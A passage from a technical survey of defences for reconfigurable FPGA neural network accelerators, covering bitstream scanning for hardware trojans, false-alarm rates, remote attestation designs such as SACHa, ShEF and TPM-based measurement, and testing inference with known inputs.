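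A larger chip can sometimes remove the need for an open port. PD-Swap would have needed only 6% more lookup tables than its chip has to keep both attention modules loaded, so a somewhat larger chip could hold both permanently, with some space left for routing. The owner would pay more for the chip and perhaps use more power. This is much less practical for Chen and colleagues' vehicle detector, whose chip cannot hold even two of the detector's four modules at once.

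Designers can also build in a limited set of circuits and use multiplexers to select between them without changing configuration memory. But this can take more logic. Morales Monge and colleagues' static design, which includes both of their mathematical functions, needs almost twice as many lookup tables as their swappable design.

Even with every port closed, the weights and instructions of a fixed accelerator still need protection. An attacker who can edit the model file could change the weights in the same way as Warnecke and colleagues' trojan, without altering any hardware. The owner should therefore sign the weights and instructions together and reject old versions, as with any other update.

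Checking the weights' hash at load time is not enough for a DPU, because the DPU keeps fetching weights from main memory while it runs. The system also has to prevent other programs and circuits from writing to that memory, or recheck the hash periodically.

Malicious instructions could make the processor skip a layer or, if the static design allows it, read memory that belongs to another program. They cannot add a sensor to the chip or read another circuit's flip-flops, because the processor has no instructions for doing so.

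## Can scanning find a malicious module before it is loaded?

Scanning a module's contents before loading it can find some malicious modules. It works best against circuits with unusual structures, such as those built to waste power. Researchers have not yet shown that a scanner can reliably find a small trojan in a neural network accelerator.

The best reason to scan is that it assesses what a file contains, which a signature check does not. A scan of the finished file might therefore reveal a trojan that an attacker got signed through a compromised build computer. Scanning also helps operators who have to accept modules from strangers.

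A scanner can look for forbidden structures, recover the circuit from the bitstream and analyse it, or use machine learning to classify the bitstream's raw bytes. None of these methods works on a properly encrypted bitstream, because its contents look like random data. The scan must therefore run before encryption or after decryption.

### Checking for forbidden structures

Scanners most often look for self-oscillating loops, such as the ring oscillator that Klix and colleagues ran on Amazon's machines. Thousands of these loops can draw enough power to crash an FPGA, and a few can serve as a sensor for spying on neighbouring circuits.

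*Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) examined the design checks on Amazon's F1 servers. Only three of the more than 5,000 rules in AMD's design software checked for such loops, and nine types of malicious circuit passed. With Amazon's permission, the researchers used one type to crash rented FPGAs. After a crash, they waited about an hour on average before they could start another server.

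To close these gaps, they improved a scanner that members of the same group had introduced in *FPGADefender* (2020). It first converts the bitstream into a netlist, which is a list of the circuit's components and connections. It then checks for:

- loops, including several kinds that AMD's rules missed
- signals that drive an unusually large number of inputs
- ports, areas and wires that the operator has forbidden
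- wire settings that would cause a short circuit
- logic that could waste power by producing many brief, unnecessary signal changes.

Each check produces a score, and the operator decides which scores are acceptable. After 30 hours, the original scanner had not finished checking a design that filled one of Amazon's FPGAs, while the improved version took 90 seconds.

The rule about forbidden ports could have caught the design by Klix and colleagues that has its own ICAP. A similar rule could reject a partial bitstream that writes outside its region.

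Scanning rules can only cover attacks that their writers anticipated. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes how researchers found ways around an early FPGA scanner soon after its release and then had to extend it. Rules can also block legitimate designs. Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty point out in *Criticality Analysis of Ring Oscillators in FPGA Bitstreams* that random number generators often contain self-oscillating loops, so a rule against such loops could block them.

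For neural network accelerators, the bigger problem is that most of the trojans described earlier consist of ordinary logic that counts, compares and selects values. Accelerators without trojans contain the same kind of logic, so a scanner that rejected it would reject nearly every module.

### Recognising wasteful circuits made of ordinary parts

Machine learning can find some power-wasting circuits that contain no forbidden structure. In *MaliGNNoma*, Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the netlists of 115 designs, 68 of them malicious. It misclassified two, missing one oscillator design and flagging a benign AES circuit. The trained network takes about 0.05 seconds per prediction. It also highlights the part of the circuit that most influenced the result, so a reviewer can start there.

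Nassar, Krautter and colleagues, in *Meta-Scanner*, tested a method suited to partial bitstreams. Their scanner compares each frame with the same frame in a blank bitstream for the region, and counts how many frames the module uses and how many of those are copies of one another. Suppose a region has 1,000 frames, of which 400 are blank and 350 have contents that appear nowhere else. Then

frames used = 1,000 − 400 = 600

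repeated frames = 1,000 − (400 + 350) = 250.

Many repeated frames suggest many copies of one small circuit, as in a bank of oscillators. The scanner combines the number of repeated frames with other information, including the design software's power estimate, to rate each module as low, medium or high risk. The operator rejects high-risk modules and runs at most one medium-risk module on each FPGA, so that a runtime monitor can identify which region to shut down if the voltage drops.

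The method was 97.9% accurate on 475 designs, of which 38% were malicious. This is evidence that scanning can work on partial bitstreams, but only for attacks on the power supply. A trojan of a few hundred lookup tables would probably have little effect on any of these measurements.

### Recovering the circuit and analysing it

To find a trojan made of ordinary logic, a defender has to work out what the circuit does. *SoK* (2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the steps:

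1. Find out which configuration bits control which parts of the chip. Manufacturers rarely publish this, so researchers generate many bitstreams with small differences and compare them.
2. Translate the lookup tables into logic functions and join the wire segments into complete connections, which gives a netlist.
3. Group the netlist's components into larger units, such as registers and adders.
4. Work out the algorithm and decide whether it does anything it should not.

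Existing tools can help with much of the bitstream analysis, but only human experts have done the final interpretation. The earlier steps are less mature than some published results suggest. Several papers report recovering a bitstream format with 100% accuracy, but one tested its method on a three-bit adder and another on a one-bit adder. According to the review, no public, peer-reviewed academic tool can recover an arbitrary netlist from a bitstream. The open-source projects that come closest are incomplete.

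FPGADefender can work from a partial netlist, as long as it contains enough to find suspicious structures. A reviewer who wants to rule out a trojan needs the complete netlist, because a single missing connection could be the one that changes the neural network's output.

Recovery is also slow. Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty cite estimates of a few hours for a simple partial bitstream and days or weeks for a complex full one.

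A company that built the module can analyse its own netlist or source code instead of recovering a netlist from the bitstream. Amazon can do the same with its customers' netlists. But this covers only trojans already present at that stage. If an attacker adds one later, it will be in the bitstream but not in the netlist.

### Do trojan detectors work on unfamiliar circuits?

Researchers have trained many detectors to find trojans in netlists, mostly using Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with trojans inserted. Papers often report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of real cases found):

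*F1* = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

A perfect detector scores 1. Trust-Hub contains several versions of the same host circuit with different trojans, so a detector can score well on a circuit because it was trained on a nearly identical one.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much detection results depend on which circuits are left out of the training data. They varied only that choice and kept the same two detectors, each of which combines the results of many decision trees. They used 16 netlists from five families of circuits, with 49,124 gates (basic logic elements), of which 340 belonged to trojans.

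| Left out of training | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One complete netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| A whole family of circuits | 0.460 | 0.464 |

The last row is the closest match for a module with a new design. In that test, the random forest found 39% of the trojan gates on average and wrongly flagged 0.31% of the normal gates. At that rate, a clean module with 50,000 gates would produce about 155 false alarms. Finding 39% of the trojan gates could still lead a reviewer to the trojan, but in the hardest family neither detector found more than 20%.

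Five families are too few to predict performance on circuits in general, and none of them is a neural network accelerator, but two other papers also report poor detection. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), a detector that used only five features of each gate scored 0.06 on standard test circuits it had not been trained on. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025), Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband inserted trojan-like circuits into much larger netlists, and leading detectors failed to find them.

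Some newer results are better. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.66% precision and 92.30% recall for a detector that analyses source code, including large designs such as processors. It could be useful to a company that has the source code of its modules. But the researchers tested it on their own dataset, and the choice of test circuits can greatly affect the results. *SALTY* (2025) lists six earlier detectors, four of which had been trained on circuits from the same families as their test circuits.

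### Classifying the raw bytes

A scanner that works on raw bytes does not need a netlist, source code or any knowledge of the bitstream format beyond where the configuration data starts. Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty looked for self-oscillating loops this way. They divided each full bitstream into 14 sections and trained one classifier per section. The system found every test file that contained such loops, and a second stage was 96.55% accurate at recognising the dangerous ones.

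Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, applied the idea to trojans more generally. Their scanner, BLADEI, runs on a PYNQ-Z1 board. It uses a neural network to look for local patterns in a 4,096-byte segment of each file. It also calculates 278 statistics for the file, such as how often each byte value occurs and how often neighbouring bytes differ. A classifier combines the information from the network with the statistics.

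Researchers made 1,383 bitstreams from 23 Trust-Hub benchmarks, varying the placement and routing settings to create many versions of each design. They trained the BLADEI detector on 80% of the files and tested it on the rest. It caught 127 of the 134 malicious files in the test set, and its F1 score, averaged over the benign and malicious classes, was 0.91.

That is a recall of about 95% for malicious files, but results on an accelerator would probably be worse. The benchmarks include encryption circuits, processors and communication circuits, but no neural network accelerators. The average file is 3.86 MB, about the size of a full bitstream for the board's chip, so the test is weak evidence about partial bitstreams. The 4,096-byte segment is about 0.1% of such a file, and a trojan may lie outside it.

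The statistics may not reveal a small trojan either. In AMD's recent chips, a lookup table holds 64 bits, or 8 bytes. The contents of the 62 lookup tables in Raptis and colleagues' trojan would therefore take up

62 × 8 = 496 bytes,

or about 0.013% of the file. The trojan's wiring would change more bytes, but so would placing and routing the honest design again with different settings.

BLADEI may therefore have learned partly to recognise the benchmarks themselves. It identified which family a design came from almost perfectly, and the researchers do not report testing it on designs left entirely out of training. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such a test could have produced a much lower score. *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025) describes an earlier version that scored 0.97 on 122 files made from only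 two kinds of design.

The researchers also left deliberate evasion for future work. BLADEI's code is public, and an attacker with a copy of the scanner could test different versions of a trojan until one passes.

### Which trojans could each method find?

The table applies the three methods to attacks from earlier sections. The entries are judgements based on how the methods work, except for the results for self-oscillating loops.

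| Malicious module | Rule check | Circuit recovery and analysis | Machine learning on raw bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many self-oscillating loops | Yes, if the rules cover that type | Yes | Yes, in tests on full bitstreams |
| Circuit with its own ICAP | Yes, if the operator forbids the port | Yes | Unknown |
| File that writes outside its region | Yes, if the scanner checks addresses | Yes | Unlikely without training on such files |
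| Neural network that draws too much power on chosen inputs | Probably not | Possibly, by simulating those inputs | Unknown |
| Small trojan that changes weights or scores | No | Possibly, if an expert knows the intended design | Unknown, and difficult if the trojan is small |

### How many false alarms would there be?

A scanner with a score of 0.91 could be hard to use if nearly all modules are benign. Suppose its precision and recall are both 0.91 on a test of *N* benign and *N* malicious files. It catches 0.91*N* malicious files, and because 91% of its alarms are correct, it raises *N* alarms in total. The other 0.09*N* alarms are false, so the scanner flags about 9% of the benign files.

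If a shared FPGA loaded 1,000 different honest modules a day, the operator would get about

1,000 × 0.09 = 90

false alarms a day. This is an illustration and not a measurement of BLADEI in use. The true rate could be higher. If BLADEI classified 91% of its roughly 277 test files correctly, it made about 25 errors. Seven were missed trojans, which would leave about 18 false alarms among 143 honest files, or 13%.

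If one module in 10,000 is malicious, the scanner would raise about 900 false alarms in 10,000 loads and would probably catch the one malicious module. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct, and staff who had to investigate every alarm might soon start ignoring them.

A scanner normally gives the same result each time it checks the same file, so a harmless module either always passes or always fails. If an accelerator loads the same few modules repeatedly, the owner could investigate each false alarm once and add that file's hash to a list of exceptions.

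### Should the scan happen at signing or at each swap?

BLADEI takes 16.4 seconds per file on the PYNQ-Z1, compared with about 10 ms for a typical module swap. Calculating the statistics and other features takes about 15 seconds of that, and the classifier takes about 1.4 seconds. Stahle-Smith and colleagues propose a circuit that would calculate the features as the file passes through it. At an estimated 84 MB per second, this would take

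3.86 MB / 84 MB/s ≈ 46 ms.

The complete system has not yet been built. Even if the circuit reached this speed, the classifier would still need about 1.4 seconds in software, which is far too long for a camera system that swaps modules for every image.

The proposed circuit would also examine the file on its way to the configuration controller, so the result might arrive after the module had loaded. The system could isolate the region until the result arrived, but this would not help if the file had already changed frames outside that region. A safer design would hold the whole file until the scan finished, then load the exact copy it had scanned.

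Scanning a module before signing it avoids most of these problems. A company that releases a new module every few months has time for a 90-second rule check, several machine learning scans and hours of expert review. It also has the source code and the netlist, and its staff can investigate false alarms before the module reaches any customer. The scan should cover the final unencrypted bitstream and run on a different computer from the one that built it. The company then signs that exact file, so the boards can check the signature at each swap without repeating the scan.

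The company can also test the module on a spare board at this stage. *A Trusted Design Platform for Trojan Detection in FPGA Bitstreams* (Shekofte, Bayat-Sarmadi and Mosanaei-Boorani, 2020) proposes dividing a design into parts and using partial reconfiguration to test one part at a time. The rest of the chip generates the test inputs and checks the outputs. In simulations of two standard circuits, this made the trojan's share of the switching activity up to about four times as large, which would make the trojan easier to trigger or to detect from power measurements. The expected outputs come from the designer, so the method can find a trojan added later but not one the designer put there.

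A scan at signing time does not protect a board that accepts unsigned files. It also does not protect a cloud operator whose customers sign their own modules, because the operator cannot rely on a customer's scan. The operator can instead scan each module once, when the customer uploads it, and keep a list of approved hashes like the one Johnson and colleagues suggest. Customers may object, because an operator who can scan a bitstream can also copy the design. Alrahis and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could do the scanning.

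Whoever scans the modules should keep copies and rescan them when new rules or detectors become available, because a module that passed an earlier scan may contain a structure that nobody knew to look for at the time.

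## Can a running FPGA prove what it is configured with?

A running FPGA can give strong evidence of its configuration, but only if the attacker does not control the component that collects the evidence. In a process called attestation, the device sends this evidence to a remote verifier, which compares it with the approved configuration. Attestation can reveal a malicious module that has already got past the signature checks and scans meant to keep it out.

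### Reading the configuration back

The most direct method reads the configuration memory of the working chip:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. A trusted component reads the configuration memory.
3. It masks the bits that change in normal use by setting them to zero.
4. It hashes the remaining data together with the nonce.
5. It signs the hash with a key that only this device holds, and returns the result.
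6. The verifier repeats the calculation on its own copy of the approved configuration and compares the hashes.

The nonce stops an attacker from loading a trojan and then resending a correct answer recorded earlier. Some designs replace steps 4 and 5 with an authentication tag calculated from a secret key that the device shares with the verifier.

Masking is necessary because readback also returns the values currently held in flip-flops. Suppose part of a frame contains 11010110, and the fifth and sixth bits belong to flip-flops. The mask has zeros in those two positions, so the component hashes

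11010110 AND 11110011 = 11010010.

Webb (2006), in *Methods for Securing the Integrity of FPGA Configurations*, built an early configuration checker on a Virtex-4 chip, where a single frame can contain the values of 128 flip-flops. The checker reads frames through the ICAP, masks the flip-flop values so that they don't affect the result, and compares the frames' hashes with stored ones. A separate circuit answers challenges from outside the chip so that a verifier can tell whether the checker is intact. Webb's test attacks swapped the wires to two lights and inverted the outputs of a circuit that tests for prime numbers.

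Accelerators often keep a neural network's weights in on-chip memory blocks. The contents of these blocks change during use, so they have to be masked, which leaves the weights in them unchecked. Most accelerators also keep weights in main memory, which readback does not cover at all. The weights therefore need a separate check alongside attestation of the circuits.

If the port is equally fast in both directions, reading takes about as long as loading, so the 3.86 MB in the earlier examples would again take about 10 ms, plus the time for hashing.

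### The expected value changes with every swap

A verifier can use the same approved configuration for years if the FPGA is never reconfigured, but an accelerator that swaps modules has a different correct configuration after each swap. Unless the verifier's copy is updated to match, the verifier will flag every authorised swap as a possible attack, and operators will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

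The earlier example of four regions with five possible modules each has 625 correct configurations. If the regions do not share frames, the device can hash each region separately and sign the list of hashes together with the nonce. The verifier then needs to store only 20 module hashes and one for the static region, rather than a hash for every configuration.

The verifier also needs current information on which module should be in each region. If it accepts any approved module, it will still detect a trojan but will miss an attacker who puts PD-Swap's prefill module where the decoding module belongs. A check that starts in the middle of a swap would read parts of two modules and match neither, so the configuration controller has to delay swaps until the check finishes reading.

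### An FPGA that attests itself

*SACHa* (Vliegen, Rabbani and colleagues, 2019) proposes a design in which the FPGA attests its entire configuration, including the circuit that does the attesting, without a separate tamper-resistant chip. The design's patent, *Configurable hardware device* (2023), explains how it works.

The static region contains an Ethernet connection, an ICAP and a circuit that calculates authentication tags. The verifier first sends enough configuration data to overwrite everything outside the static region, including parts the application does not use, which erases any malicious module there. It then writes a nonce into a small region reserved for that purpose. The static region reads back the whole configuration memory and returns a tag for it. For later checks, the verifier can leave the application in place and replace only the nonce.

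The static region could itself be malicious, and the defence against this relies on limited storage. The verifier's data is too large to fit in either the start-up memory or the memory inside the FPGA's logic, so it can only be in configuration memory, where it determines the circuits. This is plausible for a small device with almost no other storage, but the argument is much weaker for an accelerator board, which normally has a large main memory for its weights.

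The key for the tag should come from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The patent's implementation stores the key in an ordinary register instead, although according to the patent, a foolproof version needs the PUF.

According to a later comparison by Usama, Aman and Sikdar, SACHa's overhead is 8.9% in logic blocks and 9.6% in memory blocks. The patent gives clock rates but no total time. Its Ethernet circuit handles one byte per cycle at 125 MHz, so sending 3.86 MB of configuration data would take at least

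3.86 MB / 125 MB/s ≈ 31 ms,

and the readback would add about 10 ms if the ICAP moved four bytes per cycle. A full check also replaces the running application, so it suits start-up or maintenance better than the middle of a video stream.

### Testing behaviour instead of configuration

In *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices*, Usama, Aman and Sikdar test what the circuit does instead of using cryptographic hashes. They divide a design into its control logic, which moves through a fixed set of states, and its data path, which does the arithmetic. To test the control logic, the verifier chooses a starting state and a sequence of input signals, and the device returns the states it passed through and the control signals it produced. To test the data path, the verifier supplies control signals, and the device returns status signals and the time each step took. The starting state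 and inputs are random, so an attacker cannot reuse old answers.

In simulation, the method detected all five changes that the researchers made to a simple oscilloscope design, including an extra state, an altered control signal and added logic in the data path. However, they aimed their challenges at the parts they had changed, and a real verifier would not know which parts those were.

They also built a small neural network on a Zynq-7000 chip, with four inputs, two hidden layers of 10 and 8 neurons, and three outputs. The attestation circuit added 124 lookup tables to the network's 2,169, or 5.7%. Its power was 65 mW, compared with 220 mW for the network. A challenge with *L* steps takes

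0.04 + 0.03 × *L* microseconds,

not counting communication. The network's control logic has 16 states, so a 16-step challenge takes about half a microsecond. To keep the accelerator working during a test, the researchers suggest switching on a second copy of the design and testing that, then comparing the two. The copy would take about as much logic as the original, and accelerators that swap modules to save space rarely have that much to spare.

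The method has a more serious weakness for neural networks because it checks the data path's status signals and timings, not the numbers the data path calculates. A trojan that adds a large value to one class's score could leave both the signals and the timings unchanged. The slowest version of FINN-Tro might fail the timing test, but a trojan that adds no clock cycles would not. Usama and colleagues leave to future work trojans that steal data without disrupting operation.

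They also assume that the partition containing the attestation circuit and the reconfiguration logic is already safe, along with the stored configuration files and the connection to the verifier. Albartus and colleagues found that the FPGA does not protect one part of itself from a partial bitstream aimed at another, so the partition needs some other protection.

After every authorised change, the owner must update the attestation circuit and give the verifier a new copy of the design. For an accelerator that swaps modules several times a second, the owner would have to prepare these updates and copies in advance.

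### Measuring each module as it loads

A system can also hash each module as it loads and report the hash. Chaves, Kuzmanov and Sousa (2008) did this with a circuit on the FPGA that adds no delay to the load and rejects changes outside the intended region. The circuit used less than 10% of a Virtex-II Pro. Newer designs do the hashing in software that the host cannot alter.

*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) assumes that the attacker controls the host, its drivers and the cloud operator's shell, and has physical access to the board. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the company that supplies the accelerator. ShEF's main component is the Security Kernel, a small program that runs on its own processor core and uses only on-chip memory. When the chip starts, its built-in firmware hashes the Security Kernel and creates a signing key tied to that hash and that chip. If someone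 replaces the kernel, the verifier will see a different hash.

Before the accelerator loads, its supplier sends a nonce. The Security Kernel hashes the encrypted partial bitstream and returns a signed report containing this hash, the nonce and a hash of the kernel itself. If all three match, the supplier sends the decryption key, and the kernel decrypts and loads the accelerator. The kernel then keeps monitoring the configuration and debug ports.

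On an Ultra96 board, the whole process took 5.1 seconds from power-on to the loaded bitstream. A second part of ShEF encrypts and authenticates the accelerator's data in external memory, which has a much larger effect on speed during use. One convolutional layer took 1.20 to 1.35 times as long as without protection. An accelerator running LeNet took 3.20 to 3.83 times as long, mainly because it had to wait for checks on large blocks of weights. A faster authentication method reduced the lowest LeNet figure from 3.20 to 2.31. The protection for LeNet used 7.1% of the lookup tables on a large data-centre chip. These speed tests ran on Amazon's machines and assumed that attestation had already succeeded, because Amazon does not let customers change how its servers start.

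*TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM* is closer to the needs of an accelerator that swaps modules, because it records every load. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standard security component that stores measurements in special registers. Nobody can simply write a value into one of these registers. For each new measurement *h*, the TPM replaces the register's value *R* with

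*R*_new = H(*R*_old, *h*),

where H is a hash function. The final value depends on every load and on their order, so an attacker cannot remove one entry afterwards. Here the TPM is a program on the user's own server, out of reach of the board's host. Eight registers record the start-up software, one records module loads, and two more record the data that goes into and out of the modules.

The tests used three convolutional accelerators of 372 to 2,172 KB. The FPGA part of the system takes only 716 lookup tables, or 0.21% of the chip. Adding one measurement to a register took 82 ms, more than half of it due to the encrypted connection. If each swap had to wait that long, the vehicle detector by Chen and colleagues would wait about a third of a second per image for its four loads. PD-Swap's two swaps per request would add about 0.16 seconds, which a user might accept. Swaps could instead go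 ahead while the records wait in a protected queue, but the verifier would then detect a bad load slightly late.

A log kept elsewhere is useful even after an attacker has put the genuine module back. *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (2025) describes a protocol that records each attestation result, including failures, on a blockchain. The protocol checks the attestation service's software and hardware, then the user's bitstream, and only then releases the decryption key.

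Like signatures, these measurements cannot reveal a trojan that the supplier built into the module. They also give no direct evidence of what is in configuration memory an hour later.

### What if the host or the configuration controller is compromised?

In the table, "works" means a malicious module would cause a failed check or leave a record. A compromised host can always block the messages, so the verifier must treat a missing answer as a failure.

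| Design | What it trusts | Compromised host or driver | Compromised configuration controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACHa | The key, and a lack of spare memory | Works, because the verifier communicates directly with the FPGA | Unreliable if the board has spare memory |
| Usama and colleagues | The partition that loads and tests modules | Works if the module changes the behaviour that the verifier tests | Not covered, because the controller is in the trusted partition |
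| ShEF | The chip, its firmware and the accelerator's supplier | Works | Detects a replaced Security Kernel at start-up, but not one taken over later |
| TPM-based system | The chip, its firmware and the trusted software beside Linux | Works, except against physical attacks | Detects altered software at start-up, but not a later takeover |

The entries in the last column all arise because the component that loads modules in each design also measures them or stands between the verifier and the measurement. Readback is unreliable if a malicious design controls the path that reports it. The measuring component must therefore lie outside the reconfigurable logic, where no partial bitstream can change it. Similarly, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck (2026), who reviewed 110 publications in *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, consider attestation anchored in hardware stronger than a device's ordinary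 reports about itself.

This is easier on chips with built-in processor cores. ShEF's prototype ran the Security Kernel on an Arm core of a Zynq UltraScale+, but the Virtex chips in Amazon's F1 servers have no such cores. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by building the kernel's processor from the FPGA's own logic, but that puts the measuring component back where a partial bitstream might reach it. The TPM-based system keeps its measuring software on the Arm cores, although the PUF that identifies the board is still in FPGA logic.

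A separate chip on the board could measure the configuration through an external port. However, if an AMD chip has external readback disabled or is loaded with an encrypted bitstream, the configuration can be read only through the ICAP, so the measurement again depends on FPGA logic. An owner who needs both secrecy and trustworthy readback is probably better off with a chip that has a built-in processor able to read the configuration.

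Software can have flaws even when it runs on fixed hardware. The TPM-based prototype used AMD's 2020 tools, so it may have the firmware flaws that AMD patched in 2025.

### How often should the verifier check?

Periodic readback can miss a trojan that comes and goes between two checks. Suppose that the verifier checks every *T* seconds and that a trojan is present for *d* seconds, starting at a random time. If each check is almost instantaneous, the probability that one of them sees the trojan is

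min(1, *d*/*T*).

A malicious decoding module in PD-Swap might stay for one answer of 100 tokens, which takes about 3.6 seconds at the system's best speed. With a check every minute, the chance of seeing it is 3.6/60, or 6%. If the attacker did this for 12 separate answers at random times, the chance of at least one detection would be

1 − 0.94^12 ≈ 52%.

Usama and colleagues also recommend that the interval between checks be no longer than an attacker needs to insert a trojan and use it. For PD-Swap, that would mean checking at least every 3.6 seconds. This is feasible if each readback takes about 10 ms, but a trojan that the attacker needs for only a few tokens would require much more frequent checks, and readback competes with module swaps for the port.

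An attacker who knows the schedule would not act at a random time. The verifier can make its checks unpredictable, with an average gap of *T*. If a check is equally likely at every moment, the probability of detection becomes

1 − e^(−*d*/*T*).

The chance of detection is 5.8% for the single answer above, almost the same as before. It is only 63% for a trojan that stays exactly one minute, which regular checks would be certain to find. The lower chance is usually worth accepting, because regular checks offer no protection against someone who can avoid them.

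Measuring every load removes the gap, even for a module that stays only briefly, but only if no other port can write to configuration memory. The TPM-based system and its predecessor, *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023), close the processor port to ordinary Linux. If JTAG is open, or a circuit has its own ICAP, a module could still be loaded without a record. Owners can combine the two methods by recording each load and reading the configuration back at random times to look for unrecorded changes.

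### Checking inference with known inputs

An operator can also test the accelerator directly by mixing inputs with known results into the normal work and checking the outputs. This test does not depend on readback or on the component that measures modules, and it can reveal altered weights.

The comparison should use exact scores where the accelerator provides them. For example, the version of FINN-Tro that always subtracts from one class's score leaves the label unchanged on most test images, but comparing scores would reveal the change on the first image.

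Suppose a trojan changes 1% of results at random. The probability that *m* tests all miss it is 0.99^*m*, which falls below 5% at 299 tests. A camera system that processes 30 images a second could use one image each second as a test. This would take up about 3% of its capacity and reach 299 tests in five minutes. The count starts again after each swap, because earlier results provide little evidence about a new module.

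Testing with known inputs will not find a trojan that waits for a rare trigger or one that copies data without changing the answers. The test inputs should look like ordinary work and change often, since a malicious circuit could treat a small fixed set differently. A compromised host could supply the correct answers itself without using the accelerator, so the verifier needs results that the host cannot forge, such as those signed by a trusted component on the chip.
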